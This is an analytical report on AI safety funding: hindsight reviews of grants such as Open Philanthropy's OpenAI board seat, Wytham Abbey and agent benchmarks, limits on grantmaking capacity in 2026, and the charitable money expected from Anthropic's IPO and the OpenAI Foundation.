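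The most valuable result of a fellowship may be a new organization. Kidd said about 10% of MATS alumni have founded one or started a team. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, had about 19 staff by 2025, and its chief executive said it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Timaeus, which studies how AI models develop during training, had eight. Groups like these create jobs for later fellows and give senior staff practice in supervising others, which the field needs to train more people.

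## Which AI safety grants are now judged to have been mistakes?

No major funder appears to have published a full list of its failed AI safety grants. Public criticism has centered on a few decisions by Open Philanthropy: a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, the purchase of an English manor house for conferences, and about $25 million in 2024 for tests of AI agents. Berger, the funder's chief executive, seems to have publicly discussed only the manor house as a mistake, and that grant paid for community building rather than AI safety research.

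A grant can look bad in hindsight for several reasons. The funder may have ignored something it knew or could easily have found out. It may have decided well but been unlucky, since a project with a 20% chance of major success can be worth funding. Or the grant may have met the standard at the time but not a later, higher one, as happened to many grants when Open Philanthropy re-ranked its recent grants in 2023. Only a bad decision is a mistake in the ordinary sense, though a long run of bad outcomes suggests bad decisions.

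### The OpenAI board seat

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", especially a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Hoffman (2017) quoted and disputed this reasoning in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*.

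Donors had pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, so the grant was only 3% of its expected funds. Hoffman argued that if OpenAI would sell a board seat so cheaply, it must be getting the endorsement of a leading AI safety funder in return. If the money did matter, it would expand an organization that Hoffman thought was making AI more dangerous. Commenters replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and didn't need the endorsement, and that pledged money isn't yet available to spend.

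The point about pledges proved important because OpenAI has since reported total donations of about $130 million to its nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy supplied nearly a quarter.

In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one defender of the grant, who had reread messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, saw practically no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the money. The defender thought it more likely that OpenAI would have raised its next round and created its for-profit company before 2019, or that its other donors would have given more.

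A critic answered that research on new AI models is partly a matter of luck, like drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with a 1% chance of a winner each time. If OpenAI could afford N draws without the grant, 30 more would raise its chance of at least one breakthrough by:

0.99^N × (1 − 0.99^30)

If N is 100, roughly the number OpenAI's other donations would have paid for, the grant raises the chance from 63% to 73%. If N is 1,000, the grant makes almost no difference. The critic invented the odds to illustrate the argument, and the defender thought the illustration was misleading. As a board member of another AI laboratory, the defender had seen investors keep putting in money because of an exciting story and small signs of progress, without waiting for a breakthrough.

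There is less evidence about what the board seat achieved. The defender said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but gave no example of a decision this changed and was unsure what could legally be made public. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Two years later the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, then reinstated him within days after staff and investors objected. Because the whole board could not enforce that decision, one seat probably gave Open Philanthropy little power to overrule the company.

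The grant's main expected benefit is therefore hard to find, and the grant probably sped up AI progress slightly. In 2017, Hoffman described the danger of helping OpenAI grow, so Open Philanthropy did not need hindsight to see it. That is a stronger argument against the grant than OpenAI's later success, which can't show whether the decision was bad.

### Wytham Abbey

Wytham Abbey is a historic manor house near Oxford. Effective Ventures bought it in April 2022, mostly with Open Philanthropy's money, as a venue for workshops and conferences. Good Ventures lists two grants totaling £17.3 million (about $23.2 million) for the purchase, renovation and running costs, and classes them as support for the effective altruism community.

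Claire Zabel, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, explained the reasoning in *Why did CEA buy Wytham Abbey*, a forum discussion. In a survey of about 200 people interested in the funder's longtermist causes, many said that in-person events had strongly influenced them. When Open Philanthropy committed the money in November 2021, it thought these causes had more money than good projects, and it was experimenting with approving ready-to-start proposals by default. Because Effective Ventures could resell the house, staff estimated the real cost in the low millions of dollars. They knew the purchase might lose money, but probably not most of the investment.

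That estimate was badly wrong. Effective Ventures sold the house in November 2025 for £5.95 million, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). That was about 40% of the reported £15 million asking price before the purchase. The sale returned about a third of the two grants, though some of the remaining £11.4 million had paid for running events.

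Open Philanthropy had stopped funding the venue in 2024. Max Daniel, who led its evaluation, concluded from past events that the running costs clearly outweighed the benefits under the higher funding bar. The venue would have comfortably passed the bar in force before November 2022. Bad publicity was among his ten most important considerations but not his top three, and it mattered mainly because some groups might avoid a controversial venue. He called the outcome tragic because the project team had done a good job and circumstances outside anyone's control had pushed the project below the bar.

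Some people thought the mistake was selling the house rather than buying it. In *Is there going to be a post-mortem including an explanation*, a discussion of the closure, one early supporter of the purchase predicted that keeping the house would seem unwise in 2026 but would look like a good decision by the early 2030s, as the team improved and demand grew. An organizer who had held events there complained that nobody criticizes charities for renting venues, even when renting costs more per person.

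Whether owning the house was cheaper than renting depended on how often people used it. A reader suggested that owning a property costs about 5% of its value a year, or roughly $750,000 for Wytham. With 20 events a year, that is $37,500 per event, compared with perhaps $20,000 to house 25 people in Oxford for four nights. At those prices, the house would have needed about 38 such events a year to match the cost of rented accommodation, before counting staff or meeting rooms.

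Berger regretted not objecting to the grant as co-chief executive, and not only because it fell below a later standard. He had considered only the risk to Open Philanthropy, but critics mocked the house as an "effective altruist castle", and the ridicule hurt people and organizations that had nothing to do with it. Zabel also regretted paying too little attention to the effect on others. Berger still wanted the freedom to make large bets that might fail embarrassingly, but set a higher bar for purchases that could look extravagant.

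Another criticism was that Zabel recommended the grant of more than £10 million to Effective Ventures while sitting on its board. A nonprofit director said that any other member of staff could have assessed the proposal. Another participant replied that Zabel had nothing to gain personally and was on the board partly to give the funder better information. Even so, a second investigator might have been more skeptical about the resale value.

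Open Philanthropy closed the venue because of a fall in funding, which was bad luck. But the 2021 decision to fund the purchase was poor in two respects. The funder could have examined the market for country houses more closely, and it could have asked how the purchase would look to outsiders.

### Tests that models soon outgrew

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy invited grant proposals for AI agent benchmarks, because most existing ones tested short answers or games and couldn't show whether agents would soon do the work of human professionals. It wanted realistic tasks, some of which would take an expert several hours, and scores that would rise gradually as models improved. It offered $300,000 to $3 million per project and closed the call in July 2024 after awarding $25 million.

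The table shows six of the awards, worth $9.4 million in total. The first four amounts come from Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* and its records for New York University, the Center for Open Science and Algorithmic Research Group. The other two come from *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, a critical forum post.

| Recipient | Amount | Ability to be tested |
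|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | $2,937,000 | Cyberattacks |
| New York University | $2,077,350 | Cyber operations |
| Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | Checking, repeating and conducting research |
| Algorithmic Research Group | $1,052,500 | AI research and development |
| Princeton University | $1,045,620 | Software engineering |
| Carnegie Mellon University | $547,452 | Office work on the web |

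Some results came quickly. The Stanford team released *Cybench* (2024), a set of hacking challenges, in August, a month after the official award date, so it must have done much of the work before then. *ML Research Benchmark* (2024) followed in October, and *TheAgentCompany* (2024), which tests agents in a simulated software company, in December. Both acknowledge Open Philanthropy's support, though an earlier grant may have paid for *ML Research Benchmark*.

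Governments were using the benchmarks within a year, and few research grants reach their intended users that quickly. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, published in February 2025 under the organization's old name, reports that the British and American AI safety institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release with Cybench and LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark from the same program. Berger adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were also using some of the program's benchmarks.

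Models also caught up quickly. By February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat human experts in two of the five LAB-Bench categories that the funder cited. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, reports a perfect score on Cybench, which Claude Opus 4.6 had already achieved. Cybench therefore helped track the best models for at most 20 months.

A benchmark can also seem hard because the test is set up badly. Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard*, for example, which may not have received money from this program, asks agents to reproduce published research. Its creators declared it solved in December 2025, after an outside researcher ran the same model with different supporting software and they corrected some grading errors.

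Open Philanthropy wanted early warning of dangerous abilities, and the rapid rise in scores provided one, so the benchmarks' short useful life does not make these grants mistakes. The warning was incomplete, however, because Cybench does not test whether a model can find serious unknown flaws in well-defended software. Even a perfect score could not confirm that danger, though a low score could help rule it out. In its next call for proposals, Open Philanthropy asked for tasks that would take world-class experts days, and for tests that could provide strong evidence of a serious threat.

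A different objection in the forum post was that the professors leading the Princeton and Carnegie Mellon projects also built AI agents, and one had co-founded a company that built them. Max Nadeau, an Open Philanthropy staff member, had told applicants that researchers might need to build a capable agent to measure what models could do, but that most of the work should go into measurement. Open Philanthropy also considered whether benchmarks would speed up dangerous AI by giving developers a target, and judged that the benefits were greater. One commenter was mildly skeptical that the grants would produce good benchmarks, but noted that this kind of work is unusually easy for funders to check.

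Critics also thought the portfolio leaned too heavily toward evaluation, which took more than half of the technical program's money in 2024. This objection is weaker because Open Philanthropy was short of grantmakers, not money, so benchmarks mainly took up staff time that could have gone to other research. The call may have been a good use of money and still have delayed work on methods for making models safer.

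### A review of 23 early grants

The most systematic public review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), is small and old. It covers grants the Long-Term Future Fund made in November 2018 and April 2019, whose recipients had by then had about two years to produce something.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
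| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40% and found it disappointing. The rate in the table is higher, with 11 of the 23 grants (48%) meeting or exceeding expectations. Those 11 received about 40% of the money. If all six grants with little information also succeeded, the rate would be 74%. Recipients who had already done similar work did noticeably better than newcomers.

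One clear success was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His next nine videos averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000. Sempere pointed out that the extra views matter only if they lead to more researchers, more donations or some wider change, which nobody had measured.

Sempere mostly relied on brief internet searches, left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest, and judged success against one person's idea of what was reasonable to expect. Some projects that seemed to have produced nothing turned out to have unpublished or hard-to-find results. The fund also supported work outside AI safety, including a community center in Moscow. The review is a rough check on one small fund, and the success rate it found can't be applied to Open Philanthropy's much larger grants.

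### Why failures stay private

Sempere shared the individual verdicts with some of the fund's managers but did not publish them. Most recipients had taken a reasonable risk in good faith, and a public verdict could hurt their careers, especially if a quick search had missed their work. The field is small, so their next employer or funder would probably read the verdict.

Funders have their own reasons for not discussing failed grants. Criticizing a project they still support makes it harder for that project to find other donors. They may also face legal limits or fear embarrassment. Large grants such as Wytham attract attention anyway, but a failed $30,000 research project usually goes unnoticed. Missed opportunities are even harder to notice because there is no recipient to review. Two of the three lessons in Berger's account of 2023 were about acting too slowly.

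A low failure rate may mean that a funder is passing up risky grants that would do more good on average. Open Philanthropy describes its approach as "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures to get a few very large successes. Suppose a safe grant has a 90% chance of producing 2 units of good per dollar, and a risky one has a 10% chance of producing 50. The safe grant produces 1.8 units per dollar on average and the risky one produces 5. A funder that made only risky grants would fail nine times out of ten, but would do almost three times as much good on average as one that made only safe grants.

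If such a funder reported that 90% of its grants had succeeded, it would probably be choosing safer projects than it claimed or grading them generously. A high failure rate wouldn't prove that it had chosen well, because careless grants fail too. Even a funder that chose well would have about a 9% chance of no successes after making 23 of these risky grants.

Funders could reveal more without exposing individuals by recording a forecast when they make each grant and later publishing combined results for groups of grants. If about 20% of the grants given a 20% chance of success succeeded, the failures would be consistent with sound judgment. Berger says Open Philanthropy's staff already make and track predictions about the main outcomes of grants they approve, so the funder has some of the records it would need.

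## What is holding back AI safety spending in 2026?

AI safety funders now have much less staff time per dollar to check grants for mistakes. Coefficient Giving made about $400 million in public AI grants in 2025 and expected to award about $1 billion in 2026. For most of the year, it had a greater shortage of people who could find, check and set up grants than of money. Large grants to organizations it already knows need less of this work, but their results depend more on how fast the recipients can hire.

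### Spending and staff

The figures below are rough and come mostly from the funders' own announcements. The staff counts cover only people who work on AI.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) | Staff | 2026 total per staff member ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | 70 | 14 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | 13 | 27 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 2 | 125 |
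| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | 8 | 13 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 | 10 |

Longview's 2026 figure assumes that the second half of the year matches the first. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, plans to give $1 billion across all its causes, and the $250 million is an outside estimate of how much of that will go to AI safety. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit, and Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's total is the amount it recommended in September, which includes some money for other causes.

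Together these funders expected to give nearly $1.8 billion in 2026, more than three times their 2025 total. In March 2026 a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated, after about 20 minutes' work, that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. If that number was the same in both years, the average amount per grantmaker would have risen from $9–18 million in 2025 to $30–60 million in 2026.

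Berger warned in March that Coefficient Giving's AI giving might not "increase dramatically" in 2026. Starting new organizations is slow at first, and if he had to choose, he preferred faster growth in 2027 and 2028 to growth in 2026. By May, however, Coefficient Giving expected to move about $1 billion from Good Ventures alone into AI grants that year. In late July, Berger said, "We might grow a lot, in part because we want to spend faster" (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Associated Press). Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August, more than four times the monthly average it needed to reach $1 billion in a year.

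Berger's cautious forecast therefore looks wrong about awards, but it may still prove right about the work they fund. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution equaled 40% of its public AI grants in 2025. The full amount of a grant like that is counted immediately, but a new organization may need years to hire the people to use it.

### The case that grantmakers are the limit

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving told potential applicants that a new AI grantmaker would likely move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. It said that if it hired one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. It often filled fewer posts than it had planned, and it had just extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

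Coefficient Giving had also closed a request for proposals on AI governance, partly to free staff for active grantmaking. This means that staff look for an important gap, plan an organization to fill it, recruit a founder and help that person start. Coefficient Giving had dozens of such projects in mind, including a trusted scorecard for AI companies, better ways to monitor the written reasoning of AI models, and technology for checking whether countries or companies keep AI agreements. It had received no good applications for many of these gaps, so waiting for more proposals seemed unlikely to help.

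Closing the call hurt applicants without contacts, and Coefficient Giving said it would have preferred to have enough staff to do both. The former grantmaker also reported that colleagues had rejected or delayed proposals that plausibly met the funding bar because nobody had time to evaluate them. These accounts come from people trying to recruit grantmakers, but they fit the earlier record, in which technical giving more than tripled in the first full year after Open Philanthropy rebuilt its team.

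The $30 million figure still overstates what one more grantmaker adds, because money in an account isn't lost. Let M be the amount a grantmaker moves in a year, T the number of years it would otherwise wait, and v the value of a dollar given next year compared with one given today, after counting investment returns. The benefit of giving now is:

M × (1 − v^T)

If M is $30 million and v is 0.8, a one-year wait loses the equivalent of $6 million. If the shortage delays the money for five years, the loss is about $20 million. With v at 0.5, which someone might choose if they expect the most important decisions about AI very soon, a one-year wait costs $15 million. These are large benefits for one employee, but their size depends mainly on how urgent the work is and how long the shortage lasts.

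### Scott Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has worked as a temporary evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that funders had to hire more staff before giving more money. As a quick illustration, he named METR, Apollo Research, MATS, the research group Palisade, and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI, as organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already lets part-time evaluators send millions of dollars to groups like these because the groups seem good and short of money. Alexander argued that either this works and is easy, in which case Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, or it is too hard for part-time evaluators, in which case the fund is doing harm and should stop.

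He also questioned whom Coefficient Giving wanted to hire. One of its staff had earlier told him that grantmakers needed to be fairly senior, with perhaps six years of work experience. In that case, he said, the job notices should say so, because otherwise thousands of bright people would apply for jobs they had no chance of getting.

A Coefficient Giving team leader replied that generalist jobs often suited recent graduates, and that four people hired early in their careers had directed a lot of funding within 18 months. But the organization could hire only as many beginners as its managers could supervise. Another reader pointed out that all four had studied at Harvard or Oxford. The shortage therefore came partly from having too few managers and partly from very selective hiring.

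The team leader gave four reasons why a good organization might still need money:

- It wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and money from other funders is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough per dollar to meet the funding bar.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and Coefficient Giving can't investigate every grantee again every few months.
- It is waiting for a renewal or a larger grant that nobody has had time to investigate.

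Outsiders may also not know that a group that seems short of money has just won a large grant. Another participant noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of Alexander's five examples, most of them within the previous year.

Only the last two of the four reasons involve a shortage of grantmakers. More staff would not help a group that wants a different donor, and would help a group below the funder's bar only if a closer look changed the funder's mind. The reply therefore supports part of Alexander's point, since some good groups lack money for reasons that hiring at Coefficient Giving can't fix.

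His either-or argument is weaker, because some grants are much easier to judge than others. A part-time evaluator can reasonably decide that METR deserves more money after reading its work and talking to people who use it. Recruiting a founder for a new organization takes far more time, and the team leader expected the new grantmakers to spend most of their hours on such projects and on planning. The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes nearly all of its grants in response to applications.

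It is also doubtful that all five groups could have quickly used $10 million each. That sum would pay 25 researchers for a year at $400,000 each, and Apollo had about 19 staff in 2025. At the $40,800 per place that MATS quoted to donors, it would pay for about 245 more fellows, who would need roughly 200 more mentors at summer 2026's ratio of mentors to fellows. METR's share of a hypothetical extra $15 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round was only $1.2 million. The groups could have saved the money or spent more on computing, so these figures don't prove Alexander wrong, but they suggest that most of the groups could not have turned $10 million into staff within a year.

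Even if he was right about all five, $50 million is only 5% of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI in 2026. But he identified an easy improvement. If the funder already trusts a grantee and just lacks time for another investigation, it could approve a modest increase after a short check. Berger wants to shorten investigations and approvals for lower-risk grants, which would help with grants like these.

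### Founders, senior researchers and the funding bar

Some observers think the field lacks founders more than grantmakers. A funder with twice the staff can't support twice as many new organizations if its recruiters are all approaching the same few candidates. Coefficient Giving treats finding founders as part of a grantmaker's job, so the two shortages are hard to tell apart from outside. If adding grantmakers leads to more new organizations without longer founder searches, staff time was the main limit. Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have published how many searches it has started or how many failed.

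AI safety would still lack senior researchers even with enough grantmakers and founders. Berger wrote that some people Coefficient Giving tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies, which they consider about equally useful. He did not plan to match those offers, but was considering changes to make pay more competitive and expected other safety organizations to do the same. Higher pay may be necessary, but part of each grant would then go to raises instead of extra staff.

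Grantmakers come from the same small pool. Three of Coefficient Giving's longest-serving specialists in AI strategy, including Ajeya Cotra, left in 2025. Berger was sorry to lose them but glad that other organizations could now offer such work. He also saw a growing need for researchers who could turn broad ideas into funding plans. For example, a funder who reads a good theoretical paper on using AI systems for safety research still has to work out which teams to pay and what to ask of them, and more staff to process applications would not solve that problem.

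The funding bar may be too high. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker reported that the quality of technical grants stayed about the same while their total more than tripled. If that report is right, either the earlier bar had excluded many good projects or the supply of good projects had grown just as fast. Lowering the bar further would mean funding projects that the funder would currently pass over to wait for better ones.

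Some AI safety work lacks funding because the available money comes with restrictions. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so it can't pay for election campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. It also avoids some subjects by choice. Coefficient Giving has estimated that a dollar given to the AI safety projects it recommends to other donors typically does two to five times as much good as the last dollar Good Ventures gives to the field. For those projects, an independent donor may help more than another grantmaker at Coefficient Giving.

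No single explanation fits every grant. The August total suggests that Coefficient Giving can commit very large sums when it has recipients it trusts, since it can't have hired and trained most of its planned new staff by then. The evidence that a shortage of grantmakers limits spending is much stronger for new projects and unfamiliar applicants. Both kinds of grant eventually have to pay for experienced people, and approving more grants won't increase the number of those people within a year.

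### Fortunes from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on November 18, 2026, in an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of charitable money. The company has put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. About half of its employees take part in a donation program. Anthropic adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each share pledged by newer staff. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

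The table values each source at the November 23 closing price of $87.64. The employee figures are based on an estimate by the news site TechCrunch.

| Source | Value ($ billion) | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 74 | No timetable announced |
| Employees' pledged shares | 21 | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching shares | 49 | Depends on employees' donations |
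| Founders' pledges | 118 | Partly around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

These values change with the share price. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, used the last private price in October. At the offering price less than a month later, the pledge was worth $112 billion, although the founders had added nothing to it. That figure is consistent with the holdings reported by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. If seven founders with about 240 million shares each gave away 80% of them, they would give roughly 1.34 billion shares, worth $112 billion at $83 a share.

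The OpenAI Foundation's fortune is similar in size. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Bradley Olson, 2026) values its 26% stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. At the $850 billion valuation OpenAI reached earlier in 2026, the stake would be worth about $220 billion. The $1 billion the foundation plans to give away in 2026 is less than 1% of either figure.

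### From pledged shares to grants

Most of this wealth isn't available to pay salaries yet because Anthropic's insiders signed lock-up agreements, which bar them from selling their shares for a set time after a listing. For most holders, the restriction lasts up to 180 days, until about May 17, 2027, though it could end sooner after the company reports its results. The founders may have to wait up to a year to sell some of their shares. Anthropic's regulatory filing described their pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so the founders could legally withdraw them even after the restrictions end.

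According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), Anthropic's directors, staff and former staff, other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Holders can sell up to 303 million more from December 15, and more shares become available in January and February. The shares available on the first day were worth about $28 billion at the November 23 price, but nobody has reported how many the holders sold or how much they intended to give to charity.

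The founders also can't sell all the shares they have pledged at once without affecting the price. They have pledged 1.34 billion shares, more than the 1.127 billion sold in the whole offering, including the banks' extra allotment. Selling gradually would affect the price less, but would spread the donations over years.

Even after employees give their shares away, charities may have to wait for the money. Many donors use donor-advised funds, accounts that give an immediate tax deduction and let the donor recommend grants later. American law doesn't require these accounts to pay out anything each year. They held more than $326 billion in 2024, and over a third of them make no grants in a typical year. Donors who can't find advice they trust may leave their money there, which is another reason Coefficient Giving wants more grantmakers. It already advises dozens of other AI safety funders,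 and its team for working with outside donors grew from two people to ten in 2025.

Very little of this money is earmarked for AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company will keep its safety research inside the business because that work also has commercial value. It suggests the Public Benefit Fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits, give money directly to particular groups of people, or help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The company has not specified a share for independent safety research.

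Anthropic's other recent gifts follow a similar pattern. It has committed $200 million to AI's effects on work, $150 million to a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI, and $50 million to charities in the San Francisco area, beginning with $500,000 for groups such as a food bank. The closest to AI safety is a political rather than charitable contribution of $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for safeguards on AI.

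Founders and employees of AI companies may give much more to AI safety, since many have long cared about it. But charities working on other causes, such as global health and animal welfare, also hope to attract their donations. Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that wealth from leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would add about $1.9 billion a year, enough to double the 2026 total for the funders listed above.

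Some charities are preparing without knowing how much they will get. Even GiveDirectly, which does some of the simplest charitable work by sending cash to poor households, found that it needed a larger supply of cheap mobile phones before it could pay many more people. An AI safety group would have to find senior researchers, which takes longer. If it hires before the money arrives, it risks a repeat of 2022, when people left their jobs to start projects with FTX money that then disappeared. The two cases are very different, since Anthropic's shares now trade publicly and FTX's founder went to prison for fraud. But a revocable pledge of shares is still a poor basis for long commitments such as a five-year lease.

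### Donors with a stake in the companies

Much AI safety work involves checking or criticizing AI companies, so it matters who pays for it. Critics of Anthropic fear that its staff and founders will mostly fund technical research, which fits the company's view of how to make AI safe, and give little to campaigns to slow or stop AI development. Over time, researchers might also drop projects that could embarrass their donors, even if nobody asks them to.

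Anthropic's gift to Public First Action is some evidence against this, because it funds pressure on the whole industry. But an AI company can more easily support a group that wants safeguards than one that wants the company to stop. Anthropic has also ruled out using the shares in its Public Benefit Fund for lobbying or political giving, so they can't fund lobbying for either weaker or stricter rules.

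The conflict is most direct for groups that test AI models. The Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the match together amount to about 1.65 billion shares. On November 20 the share price fell by 8.5%, which reduced their value by nearly $14 billion. If an evaluator's report on a dangerous model caused a similar fall, it would shrink the pool of money from which the evaluator hoped to get its next grant. Donors can weaken this link by selling their shares first and letting someone else choose the recipients. The OpenAI Foundation can't easily separate itself from OpenAI, because it appoints the company's board.

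Coefficient Giving isn't fully independent of these companies either. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to Pollard, a spokesperson said that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not personally profit, but did not name the nonprofit. The money available for their giving may still depend on Anthropic's share price. A grantee that takes money from Anthropic's employees to rely less on Coefficient Giving could therefore end up with two donors whose budgets fall at the same time.
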